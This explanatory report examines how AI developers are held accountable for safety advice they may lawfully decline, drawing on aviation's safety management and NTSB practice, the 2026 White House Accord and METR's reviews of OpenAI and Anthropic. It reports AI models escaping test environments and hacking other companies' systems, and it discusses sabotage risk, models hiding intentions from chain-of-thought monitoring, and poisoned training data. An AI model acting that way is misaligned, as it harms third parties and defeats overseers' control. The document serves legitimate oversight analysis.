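# Accountability for AI developers' safety practices when regulator guidance is non-binding

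## What is non-binding safety guidance, and what guidance do AI developers receive?

Non-binding safety guidance is safety advice that companies have no legal duty to follow. A public body either issues it or agrees it with the companies concerned. Governments use it in most industries where accidents can kill people. Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Most of what the US federal and British governments offer them on safety is non-binding guidance.

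A regulator can penalise a company for breaking a rule even if no one was harmed, but a company does not break the law merely by declining to follow guidance. A court might later ask whether a careful company would have followed the guidance, but any legal consequence would then come from the harm or from some wider duty.

When guidance is non-binding, responsibility, accountability and liability can fall on different people or organizations. Suppose a government institute advises a developer to repeat its biological-weapons tests after connecting a model to the internet. The engineer has responsibility because running the tests is her task. The executive who decides whether to repeat them has accountability because he must explain his decision, whatever it is, to the board or later to an investigator. Liability is the legal consequence, such as damages that a court orders the company to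 pay after someone misuses the model. Guidance alone creates no liability. It also doesn't assign accountability, so if nobody in the company had the job of deciding whether to follow the advice, nobody can be asked afterwards to explain why it was or wasn't followed.

### Degrees of force

Plain advice is the weakest kind of guidance, and the recipient may ignore it without explanation. One example is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, published in January 2023 for voluntary use. The framework sorts risk work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage.

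A legislature can make advice optional and still require the recipient to respond to it. In England and Wales, a coroner whose investigation finds a continuing danger to life must report it to whoever has the power to act, which can be a private company. The recipient has 56 days to reply in writing, either describing the action it has taken or plans to take, with a timetable, or explaining why it will do nothing. The coroner cannot order any particular measure. The law sets no fine for failing to reply, so most of the pressure comes from publication of the reports and replies.

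Under "comply or explain", companies must publish their explanations on a fixed schedule. Companies with a main listing in London must state in each annual report whether they followed the UK Corporate Governance Code and, if not, which provisions they departed from and why. The Financial Reporting Council writes the code, but the listing rules require the explanation, and shareholders judge it.

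The strongest kind of non-binding guidance shifts the burden of proof. Great Britain's workplace regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, issues approved codes of practice under a 1974 act. Ignoring a code is not itself an offence. But if prosecutors charge a company with breaching the underlying safety law and show that it did not follow the relevant part of the code, the court will treat the breach as proved unless the company shows that it met the law some other way. A company that did follow the code can cite that in its defence. Companies can also demonstrate compliance with a statute by following the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

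These documents are binding only when something outside them, such as a presidential order, requires their use. NIST's Cybersecurity Framework is the clearest example. Private companies may choose whether to use it, but a presidential order has required federal agencies to use the same text since May 2017.

### Who issues the advice

Some bodies that issue non-binding guidance can also issue binding orders. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can force a recall of cars, but in September 2017 it issued voluntary guidance on automated driving and invited companies to publish their own safety assessments. In June 2021 it ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. Companies that receive voluntary guidance from such an agency know that binding requirements may follow.

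The government bodies that know most about frontier models cannot demand access to a model or stop its release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST, and Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the science and technology ministry, test models that developers agree to share. According to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*, Google, Microsoft and several others agreed in May 2026 to give the US government access to their models for national security purposes. CAISI's predecessor drafted advice specifically for frontier developers in July 2024 and again in January 2025. The drafts recommend that a developer forecast a model's dangerous capabilities, plan for theft of the model, measure the risk of misuse and decide before release whether its safeguards are enough.

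Standards bodies write guidance for whole industries. NIST is both a standards body and a government agency. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is a federation of national standards bodies. In December 2023, ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how organisations manage their AI work. A company can pay an outside certifier to check whether it meets the standard. The law generally doesn't require this, but a customer can make certification a contractual obligation.

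Finally, governments negotiate pledges. President Biden brokered voluntary safety commitments with leading AI companies in July and September 2023. Unlike advice, a pledge publicly commits the company to act.

### The White House Accord of September 2026

The most prominent current pledge is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six executives signed on 29 September 2026. (Trump told federal agencies the same day to use the term "super intelligence" for artificial intelligence.) Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* gives the accord's subtitle as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" and lists the six executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Amazon's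 founder Jeff Bezos and the heads of AMD and Palantir attended the meeting but did not sign.

The commitments, which fit on one page, followed a series of testing incidents. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its Claude models got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems without authorisation, and that OpenAI and Meta had disclosed testing incidents of their own. Each company promised to set up four layers of control. On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met the companies again and added dates to the commitments.

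| Layer | What each company undertook in September | Date set on 3 December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models (whether they behave as intended) in training and in use, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats; keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | Announce a roadmap and timeline by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
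| Internal team | Check that the controls, monitoring and detection work, and see that the company fixes any faults | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | Have an independent outsider assess whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Have independent directors oversee the controls, receive reports from the teams and auditors, and see that the company fixes any faults | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance |

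The accord's quoted text reads more like a promise than press paraphrases suggest, though some sentences commit the companies more firmly than others. Infosecurity Magazine paraphrases the layers as things that companies "should" do, and other press accounts use similar language. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) contains the longest quotations from the text, which makes it useful for the wording even though the outlet is partisan. In those quotations, each layer opens with a verb such as "implement" or "designate", without "must" or "shall". Near the end, the signatories write that their companies "are committed to doing this" whether or not anyone requires these controls.

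The Accord sets no penalty for companies that break their commitments. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, presented it to reporters as a statement of principles and voluntary commitments. Trump called it "morally binding" and predicted that the companies would police each other. The Accord also lets the companies decide how to measure compliance. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it establishes no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. Two developers could therefore hire different auditors to run different tests, and both could claim full compliance. The signatories did agree to meet regularly to work out standards and best practices, which may reduce these differences over time.

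The December dates make only some of this more definite. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) repeats Semafor's description of them as official deadlines for four central goals of a "nonbinding accord", but the reported terms include no provision for a company that misses one. The White House statement quoted by CNA (2026) seems carefully worded. The companies "committed" to minimum internal standards, but each one only "will aim to have" an independent board committee meet. The fullest version of the roadmap is in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, and CNA's shorter version agrees with it in substance. Under the roadmap, an announcement of when the technical controls will come is due on 31 December, but no date has been reported for the controls themselves.

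The order of the deadlines is also odd. A company has to hire its auditor a month before it has to have the minimum standards that the auditor would presumably check it against. Its board committee may then review compliance on the same day those standards are due. Neither CNA nor Sputnik mentions a date for a first audit report or any commitment to publish one. The roadmap is the only December milestone that the companies agreed to announce, so outsiders may have to take a company's word that it met the others. None of the dates had arrived when the White House released its statement.

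### Testing before release

Trump had already set up a separate arrangement in the summer. For this one, the White House published the founding text but not the part that matters most to a developer. The text is *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, listed in the Federal Register as Executive Order 14409. In it, Trump gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency 60 days to build two things.

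The order provides for a classified process to benchmark the cyber capabilities of AI models and a voluntary framework for developers. Officials use the benchmarking to set a threshold, and the NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides which models count as a "covered frontier model". Under the voluntary framework, a developer may ask the government whether a model under development meets this definition. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. The 30 days count back from the release to partners, which can come well before the public release, though press accounts often blur this distinction. The order states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models.

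Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reports that the administration cut the order's window from 90 days in an earlier version to 30, and quotes Politico calling the change a victory for the industry. The order's scope is also narrow. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) describes a policy built around cybersecurity and national security, with broader AI safety as a secondary concern. Under the order's wording, a model that could help someone make a pathogen but had weak hacking skills would not qualify for coverage.

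On 4 August the White House reviewed a draft of its framework for evaluating AI models with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies. It had no plans to publish the final version, according to Forlini (2026), *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. An official said that month that the framework was final (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). It was still not public on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

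Outsiders therefore cannot tell where the threshold lies or which companies take part. The order allows officials to share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", but it does not cover advice on how to act on them. Suppose the NSA's testers find in week two that a model can break into power-grid software. The published order does not specify whether they would put a recommendation in writing, whom in the company they would send it to, or whether the company would have to answer before releasing the model. The framework may cover all of this, but only the participants would know.

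The term "voluntary" also needs qualification. Ropes & Gray (2026), a law firm, describes the order as voluntary in form but involving substantial institutional machinery, run in part by an intelligence agency. The government also has other powers. Forlini reports that in June it placed Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models under export controls, which effectively took them off the market, and then worked with the company on security before letting them return. A developer that declines a 30-day test breaks no rule, but the government has recently shown that it can take a product off the market.

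### Britain and Japan

The British government has relied on non-binding guidance since March 2023, when it set out five AI principles for existing regulators in a policy paper and chose not to put them into statute. In January 2025 it added a voluntary code of practice for the cyber security of AI, with thirteen principles that range from staff training to the disposal of old models. The code uses "shall" for what it calls requirements and "should" for recommendations, but a company may lawfully disregard both, which is a reason not to read too much into the verbs of the White House Accord. The AI Security Institute remains the main channel for guidance on frontier models, and its work depends on developers' consent.

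Japan has put its advisory approach into law. A 2025 act on the promotion of AI requires businesses to cooperate with government AI measures. It also directs the government to look into cases where AI has harmed people's rights and to advise and guide the businesses involved. Two ministries had already published detailed expectations in business guidelines in April 2024. Japan's approach is slightly stronger than plain advice because businesses have a general legal duty to cooperate, but the act contains no penalties, so those that don't cooperate mostly risk embarrassment.

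### The case for guidance, and the case against

Supporters of guidance first argue that it is faster to issue. A US agency that wants to bind companies must usually publish a proposed rule and consider public comments first, but it can skip those steps for a general statement of policy. A slower process can fall behind the technology. The European Commission's AI bill of April 2021 had no specific provisions for general-purpose models, and legislators had to add them when the technology was already in wide use. The Accord went from signature to dated milestones in about nine weeks.

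Another reason to use guidance is that nobody yet knows which tests best predict whether a model will cause serious harm. A rule that named today's tests could oblige companies to keep running them after better ones exist. The Accord's signatories took roughly this view when they wrote that it "may make sense" to turn the measures into law as the technology develops. Guidance would then let governments try out measures before making them binding. The companies also hold most of the relevant knowledge, as well as the models, so a government that wants to learn from them has reason to stay on good terms. In September, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, the vice president praised the Trump administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

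The first objection is that a pledge covers only the companies that sign it, and several of the largest technology companies present on 29 September did not. A signatory that delays a release to follow costly advice also bears the cost alone if its rivals carry on, so competition rewards the least careful companies. Trump's answer is that companies will behave because they themselves are at stake if something goes wrong. That holds when the harm falls on the developer, but in July 2026 OpenAI's models hacked into Hugging Face, a separate company that had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests.

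Secrecy makes things worse because the public can't judge the advice or the response to it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, whom Forlini quotes, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that regular meetings among competitors to set standards may raise antitrust concerns, and notes that plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development. Companies obeying a statute would probably face less antitrust risk than companies that had agreed among themselves. The law firm also notes that several states have passed their own laws and that Congress is considering a bill with many of the Accord's principles, so the federal preference for guidance may not last.

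The arguments for non-binding guidance are strongest on the content of safety measures, because lawmakers have good reason not to write a safeguard into law if nobody is sure which one works. They have much less reason to let a company reject a safeguard without telling anyone. A coroner's 56-day deadline and the comply-or-explain rule for listed companies both let the organisation choose its measures but still require an answer. Neither the June order nor the reported terms of the Accord include such a requirement for AI developers.

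## How does a safety management system turn advice into a decision?

Airlines deal with hazards through a safety management system, a standard set of duties and routines that covers the whole organisation. They can use the same system to decide what to do with advice that they may lawfully decline. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, specifies the framework in Annex 19 to its founding treaty, and ICAO's *Safety Management Manual* (SMM, Doc 9859) explains how to apply it. Every element applies to every company the framework covers, though each company fits the details to its own size and work.

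The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires airlines to have a safety management system under a rule called Part 5, which it first issued in January 2015. The current text is in *Safety Management Systems*, in the government's online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR). In 2024 the FAA extended the rule to charter operators, air-tour companies and many aircraft manufacturers, and existing companies in these groups have until May 2027 to comply. Part 5 requires an airline to have a process for assessing hazards but mostly leaves the outcome to the airline, which can still reject an FAA suggestion.

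### The four components

ICAO and Part 5 divide the system into the same four components: safety policy, risk management, assurance and promotion.

In its written safety policy, the company states its safety objectives, commits the necessary resources, explains how employees should report hazards and defines unacceptable behaviour. The company must also define who is accountable for what, from the top executive down.

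Risk management begins when a company introduces or changes a system, writes a new procedure, or discovers a hazard or a failing safeguard. Part 5 defines a hazard as a condition or object that could foreseeably contribute to an accident or incident, and risk as the combination of how severe the hazard's effect would be and how likely it is. Staff identify the hazards, assess the risk from each and design safeguards. Before using a safeguard, they must judge whether the risk will be acceptable with it in place.

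Assurance means checking whether the safeguards do what their designers predicted. The company audits its operations, investigates incidents and runs a confidential reporting system for employees. It must also investigate hazard notices from outside. If a safeguard does not work, staff take the problem back to risk management and start again. Promotion covers training and communication, including a duty to explain to employees why a procedure has changed.

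### The accountable executive

Part 5 requires each company to identify one accountable executive, who must have final authority over the operations that the FAA has authorised, control the money and staff those operations need, and retain "ultimate responsibility" for their safety. A safety director who has to ask someone else for a budget does not qualify. If an investigator later asks why the airline never paid for extra simulator sessions, the accountable executive can't reply that someone else controlled the budget.

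The accountable executive signs the safety policy and reviews it regularly, makes sure the system works across the company, reviews safety performance and orders corrections when it falls short. The executive must also designate enough managers to run the system from day to day and report back regularly. Because one person isn't expected to decide on every hazard, the company must identify which levels of management may accept risk, although Part 5 doesn't say what those levels should be.

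### One alert, step by step

The FAA's main channel for urgent advice to airlines is the Safety Alert for Operators, or SAFO. FAA's *Safety Alerts for Operators* (2006), an internal order, describes the recommended steps as nonregulatory and voluntary, and leaves operators responsible for implementing them. Alerts can be loosely worded. FAA's *SAFO 23002* (2023) asked airline managers to review a list of items and consider further steps, including changes to procedures or training, "if appropriate". A later alert, covered by AIN (2025), asked operators and pilots to evaluate the risks of accepting visual approaches.

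The alerts still put some pressure on airlines. The FAA's web page *Safety Alerts for Operators (SAFOs)* describes their content as especially valuable to airlines in meeting their statutory duty to provide the highest possible degree of safety. AVweb reported that the trade association NATA asked the agency to drop that sentence from future alerts, arguing that the FAA should not imply that airlines are unsafe if they don't follow the recommendations. The sentence was still on the FAA's page in May 2026.

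One example is SAFO 09003, which the FAA issued on 4 February 2009. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2010) describes how an FAA inspector heard a first officer's mobile phone make a ringing sound during a take-off run, just before the speed at which the crew must commit to flying. The distraction could have led the pilots to abandon the take-off unnecessarily. The airline had no rule against leaving phones switched on in the cockpit, and its checklists did not mention them. In the SAFO, the FAA recommended that directors of operations at all airlines and charter companies check whether their procedures reminded crews to turn phones off, and review what their training covered.

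Suppose an airline receives the same alert today. Someone first has to notice it. The FAA posts alerts on a website and, in its *Announcement of Safety Alert for Operators (SAFO) Web Site* (2006), told operators to check the site periodically. AVweb reported that an airline's operating specifications also require it to designate a representative to receive the alerts. Deciding what to do about an alert is a bigger job than receiving it, and Part 5 does not require the airline to name a person responsible for each piece of advice.

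The airline has to supply that step itself. eCFR's *Management personnel required for operations conducted under part 121 of this chapter* lists a full-time director of safety and a full-time director of operations among the people every airline must have. In this example, the director of safety logs the alert and assigns it to the director of operations, with a deadline for answering.

The next step is to decide whether the alert is relevant, which depends mostly on facts, such as whether pilots carry phones in the cockpit and whether any checklist tells them to switch the phones off. If a checklist already did, the owner could record that and close the entry. At the invented airline, the manual bans phone use during taxi and take-off, but no checklist mentions it, so the alert is relevant. The director of safety reviews that finding, because the director of operations would have to pay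 for any changes.

Staff then assess the risk. Part 5 requires the company to have a method for determining what risk is acceptable, but it doesn't prescribe one. Many companies use a matrix that ranks likelihood and severity. In the illustrative version here, each is ranked from 1 to 5, and the score is the product of the two ranks.

| Likelihood | Negligible (1) | Minor (2) | Major (3) | Hazardous (4) | Catastrophic (5) |
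|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (5) | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
| Occasional (4) | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
| Remote (3) | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 (before) | 15 |
| Improbable (2) | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 (after) | 10 |
| Extremely improbable (1) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

At this airline, the manager of the unit concerned may accept a score of 4 or less. The chief operating officer, who sits above the unit, must sign for a score from 5 to 9. Nobody may accept a score of 10 or more, so the airline must add safeguards or stop the activity.

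The assessors worry that a phone could ring while the aircraft is moving at high speed, startling the crew into braking and sending the aircraft off the end of the runway. They rate the severity of this outcome as hazardous (4) and its likelihood as remote (3), for a risk score of 4 × 3 = 12. A checklist item and a training module would make a ringing phone less likely, reducing the likelihood to 2. Severity stays at 4 because a phone that does ring would be just as distracting, so the predicted score is 8.

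The risk score is less certain than it looks because the alert describes a single event, so the starting likelihood is largely a guess. If the assessors had started at "improbable", the risk would have scored 8 without any safeguard, and the chief operating officer could have signed it off unchanged. Multiplying ranks also hides important differences. A frequent but trivial event and an extremely improbable catastrophe both score 5, though few people would treat them alike. The matrix is still useful because assessors have to write down their assumptions, which someone else can then challenge.

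The airline can now adopt the advice, adapt it or decline it. It might adopt the checklist item but adapt the training advice by adding ten minutes to an existing course instead of writing a new one. It could also decline everything and explain why 12 was the wrong score. In each case, the director of operations records the decision and the reasons for it.

The chief operating officer then has to accept or refuse the residual risk, the risk that remains after the safeguards. A score of 8 is acceptable but not small. Before signing, the officer might ask what would lower it to 4, such as having pilots stow their phones outside the cockpit. If the officer decides this isn't worth the trouble, the record shows who decided and on what evidence.

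To implement the change, the airline prints the new checklist, trains the pilots and tells them why it changed. A few months later, it has to find out whether pilots are doing anything differently. It could put observers on a sample of flights or look for mentions of phones in confidential reports. The owner should close the entry only after this check. Part 5 requires the airline to evaluate whether its safeguards are effective, and an ineffective one goes back to risk assessment.

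Two incidents from 2009 show why a written ban isn't enough. On 12 February, eight days after the FAA issued the alert, a Colgan Air turboprop flying for Continental crashed near Buffalo, New York, killing 50 people. Colgan's phone policy matched earlier FAA guidance, but the first officer had sent a text message after the aircraft left the gate, minutes before take-off. The NTSB did not link the message directly to the accident. In October, two Northwest pilots became absorbed in their laptops, although company policy prohibited personal computers in the cockpit. They were out of radio contact for over an hour and flew about 100 miles past Minneapolis.

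Part 5 is less clear about whether a company must keep a record when it declines to follow an alert. The company must keep the results of risk management for as long as the resulting safeguard remains relevant, but a declined alert may produce no safeguard. It must also keep the results of assurance work, which includes investigating hazard notices from outside, for at least five years. An airline that treats an FAA alert as such a notice will therefore have a record of what it decided, but the rule doesn't explicitly include FAA alerts among these notices.

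### The duty to reply

An airline that follows all these steps still has no general duty to tell the FAA what it decided about an alert. Congress has, however, created a duty to reply to safety recommendations from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents. The NTSB can't compel anyone to act on them.

Under the U.S. Code, the secretary of transportation must answer each NTSB recommendation in writing within 90 days. The secretary must say whether he or she intends to adopt the recommendation in full, in part or not at all, and must give a timetable for anything adopted and detailed reasons for anything refused. The NTSB publishes the recommendations and replies in a free online database. The secretary also reports to Congress each year on airline recommendations that the department has refused or not yet finished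 carrying out, and explains any missed deadlines.

The department set out how it meets this duty in *U.S. Department of Transportation Procedures for Handling National Transportation Safety Board Recommendations* (2026), an order that took effect on 28 July 2026 and replaced one from 1994. Urgent recommendations get a reply within 30 days. Each of the department's agencies, including the FAA, designates a liaison officer and meets the NTSB at least quarterly. The agencies must also tell the department's policy office about serious disagreements, including those that have stalled over regulatory cost. The agency still makes the decision, but its leaders can't let a costly recommendation lapse without telling that office.

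The department's order is softer than the statute in one respect. Congress referred to a refusal, but the department tells its officials to "identify barriers that prevent adopting the recommendation". An official could use that wording to present a choice not to adopt a recommendation as an inability to do so, although the reply must still explain the reasons.

This part of the law obliges only the secretary to answer the NTSB's recommendations. The NTSB also addresses recommendations to airlines, manufacturers, unions and trade associations, and it follows up with them even though they have no such duty. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* web page says the agency monitors each recommendation until it is closed, which usually takes several years.

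During that time the NTSB grades the response. *Aviation Recommendations*, from the department's pipeline and hazardous materials agency (PHMSA), lists the grades for open recommendations, which include acceptable, acceptable alternate and unacceptable. Closed recommendations have a wider range of grades. In a letter to an agricultural aviation group, the NTSB gave the grade "Closed—Exceeds Recommended Action" for safety guidance that went beyond the request (NTSB, 2025). It kept another recommendation at "Open—Unacceptable Response" because the FAA had declined to issue an advisory alert about using onboard video to monitor air-tour pilots (NTSB, 2024).

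The NTSB can also give a refusal a good grade if the reasons are convincing. In 1995 it asked the FAA to require airlines to keep records of how well each pilot performed in training. The FAA replied that putting instructors' subjective opinions in a permanent file could turn training into punishment. The NTSB accepted the argument in 2000 and closed the recommendation as "Reconsidered". It returned to the subject ten years later, after the Buffalo crash, because Colgan's records were not detailed enough to show the captain's repeated difficulties. The FAA had put its objection in writing, so investigators could answer it directly. They pointed out that a previous employer had recorded specific observations that were not subjective, such as flying ten knots too slowly.

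By the NTSB's own count, recipients act on most of its recommendations. The trade magazine ISHN reported in July 2019 that they had acted favourably on more than 80 percent of the roughly 14,900 issued since the agency's founding, and that about 1,200 were open at any time. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009) puts the rate between 80.5 and 82.5 percent in every year from 1988 to 2008. Such steady rates look like cumulative figures, which would hide a bad year. Neither source covers the 131 recommendations, 14 of them urgent, counted in NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* (2025), many of which will take years to close. The 2019 figure is therefore best read as a long-run average across all recipients and kinds of transport.

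Recipients sometimes don't carry out important recommendations. In January 2025 an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan Washington National Airport, killing 67 people. The NTSB later cited the FAA's failure to implement earlier recommendations as part of the probable cause, including one on equipment that receives the positions of nearby aircraft. The FAA had been required to reply to the recommendations, which created a public record of the disagreement, but that duty did not require it to carry them out.

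### Where the process fails

Advice can go unheeded when nobody is responsible for acting on it. Before the Buffalo crash, the FAA had issued two alerts on matters the investigation later raised. One, from April 2006, covered fatigue and the "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars non-essential conversation during critical phases of flight. The other, from October 2006, recommended extra training and oversight for pilots who kept failing checks, and the captain had failed several. The NTSB found no evidence that Colgan had started any of the recommended actions, and the FAA inspector in charge of overseeing the airline testified that he hadn't known about the training alert.

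The NTSB attributed the accident mainly to the captain's wrong response to a stall warning, with lapses in cockpit discipline among the contributing factors, so it would be too much to conclude that the alerts could have prevented it. But nobody could show what Colgan had decided about them. A manager might have read the alerts and rejected them for good reasons, or nobody might have opened them. Part 5 did not yet exist, and the airline had no duty to record an answer, so an outsider could not have told the two cases apart.

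The FAA's procedures left a similar gap. Airlines were responsible for acting on its alerts, but nobody had the job of checking whether they did. Under the agency's 2006 order, alerts gave inspectors no duties beyond their agreed work programmes. NTSB's *FOQA Programs, FAA Oversight, and SAFO Process*, a presentation on the Colgan investigation, notes that the agency did not routinely track whether airlines adopted the alerts. The FAA cited its inspectors' workload as the reason.

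The test of relevance is vulnerable in a different way, because the person who knows most about an operation is usually the one whose budget would pay for a change. If that person finds that an alert "does not apply here", the process ends before anyone calculates a score. Part 5 regulates who may accept a risk, but it doesn't stop the unit that would bear the cost from deciding that there is no risk to accept. Colgan had recently grown by about 30 percent, adding 15 aircraft and the pilots to fly them, and it needed captains. The NTSB did not attribute the airline's inaction to cost, but a manager in that position would have had an obvious reason to decide that an alert about extra training was meant for other airlines. Having a second person review findings of irrelevance, as in the phone example, is an easy precaution.

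A recommendation can also be closed while the hazard remains, and the NTSB has made this mistake itself. In 1996 it asked the FAA to ensure that airline dispatchers gave crews all relevant weather warnings. The FAA issued a bulletin to its inspectors, and the NTSB closed the recommendation as "Acceptable Action" in August 1997. Twelve years later, the weather document for the Colgan flight lacked the icing warnings in force along its route, though the NTSB judged that those warnings would probably not have changed the outcome. Investigators had found similar omissions at Pinnacle Airlines and Alaska Airlines in 2007.

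Something similar happened with programmes that analyse recorded flight data. In 2007 the NTSB asked the FAA to "strongly encourage" regional airlines to adopt them. The FAA spoke at industry conferences and published guidance, and the NTSB closed the recommendation in January 2008. By July 2009 only three regional airlines had such a programme planned or under way. The FAA had done what the NTSB literally asked, because encouraging airlines did not require persuading them.

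A recommendation should be closed only after someone checks what effect the response had, but that check is easy to skip. In 2005 the NTSB wanted airlines to obtain the records of applicants' failed flight tests. Instead of writing a rule, the FAA revised its guidance to tell airlines that they could request the records. The NTSB was willing to accept this if the FAA surveyed airlines to see how many did so, but the FAA never carried out the survey. At the Colgan hearing, the FAA's programme manager could not say how many airlines requested the records, though only one or two had contacted him about it. The NTSB downgraded the FAA's response to unacceptable.

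After the crash, the NTSB asked the FAA to check how airlines had responded to its alert on extra training. Between June and September 2009, FAA inspectors visited about 85 airlines that lacked a more advanced training scheme. Almost three years after the alert, 62 had the full recommended programme, 15 had part of one and 9 had none. (These figures add up to 86, a discrepancy the NTSB pointed out.) According to the FAA, all 24 airlines without a full programme had developed programmes by January 2010. The alert was still not binding, but an inspector had now asked each airline what it had done about it. The crash and pressure from Congress presumably helped too. The NTSB had not established how well the new programmes worked.

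## What do AI developers do with advice from governments and outside reviewers?

Frontier developers seldom publish how they responded to particular safety advice. Most of the detailed examples involve METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models and reviews developers' risk assessments. Developers are as free to decline METR's recommendations as they are to decline non-binding government guidance. METR's published reviews are probably the best public evidence of how these companies treat advice in general.

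### OpenAI's answers on gpt-oss

In August 2025, when OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b as an open-weight model, it gave an unusually detailed account of how it handled outside advice. Anyone can download and retrain an open-weight model, and the developer can't withdraw it after release. Before the release, OpenAI trained a malicious version of the model to estimate how much it could help an attacker with biological weapons or hacking. OpenAI asked METR, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to criticise the method. They read a draft of the study and had an hour to question the researchers.

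According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), outside reviewers made 22 recommendations and OpenAI acted on 11. These included nine of the 12 recommendations that the reviewers had marked as highly urgent and two of the other ten. Among other changes, OpenAI added a test of whether the model could find mistakes in laboratory procedures, updated a virology test and reported separately the cases in which a model failed only because it refused to answer.

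OpenAI published its reasons for declining the remaining three urgent recommendations:

- **Give the model several attempts at every test and keep the best result.** OpenAI replied that it had done part of this elsewhere and expected little more from repeating everything.
- **Drop ProtocolQA, a test of fixing faulty laboratory protocols, from the criteria for dangerous capability.** The objection was that the test captures real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it because nothing else gave the same warning.
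- **Calculate how far an open model could fill in the answers that closed models refuse to give.** OpenAI expected to learn little, because its closed models already answered nearly all of the harmless stand-in questions.

Keeping ProtocolQA was arguably the more cautious choice, so the share of recommendations a company adopts is a poor measure of its safety. OpenAI's reply about repeated attempts is weaker, because it gave no figure for the gain it expected. OpenAI published no reasons for declining the other eight recommendations, although METR reports that the company explained its refusals to the reviewers. It also did not name who made each decision.

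METR had made 17 of the 22 recommendations. METR (2025) understood OpenAI to have incorporated nine of them, but the figures in METR's table add up to eight. METR and OpenAI disagreed about one urgent recommendation. METR wanted clear criteria for deciding when a model's capability is "High", the level at which OpenAI's safety framework calls for stronger safeguards. OpenAI listed this as implemented, but METR counted it as only partly addressed because OpenAI had described a "holistic process" and had not published the criteria. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds in advance, but it did not share them.

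OpenAI also limited the reviewers to recommending tests or ways of drawing out dangerous capabilities, and only ones it could carry out within 14 business days. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the model. The 50 percent adoption rate therefore applies to advice that OpenAI had already defined as manageable. A nondisclosure agreement also let OpenAI approve METR's account before publication. OpenAI had METR remove a reference to differences between the draft study and the published one. That reference would have helped outsiders see what the advice had changed.

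OpenAI has since said that the feedback changed its final training process, and METR's account supports this. There is less evidence that advice could have changed the decision to release the model. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group received METR's recommendations, reviewed the testing and concluded that even the malicious version did not reach the High level.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

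METR reviewed three of Anthropic's risk assessments between August 2025 and May 2026. In the first, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own. The most useful step in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) was asking Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assumptions.

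One assumption concerned the model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering. Developers read this text for signs of bad intentions, but if training penalises a model for revealing them, the model may learn to leave them out. Anthropic first answered that it had put negligible pressure of this kind on Opus 4. After METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. It revised parts of the report and later discussed the problem publicly.

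During that two-month review, the number of problems METR listed fell from 17 minor and 6 significant to 9 minor and 3 significant. Some of the remaining problems were new, so Anthropic had resolved more than 11 of the original 23. Anthropic also followed METR's suggestion to describe in general terms some information it had removed from the public version.

The second review covered a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR asked more than two dozen questions, and Anthropic produced a revised draft within three weeks. METR (2026) published separate reviews of the original and revised drafts, which makes the effect of its criticism easier to trace. An appendix to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) lists two significant and six minor problems that the revision removed. Most were gaps in the argument. For example, METR had objected that Anthropic didn't explain why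 poisoned training data would struggle to compete with ordinary data.

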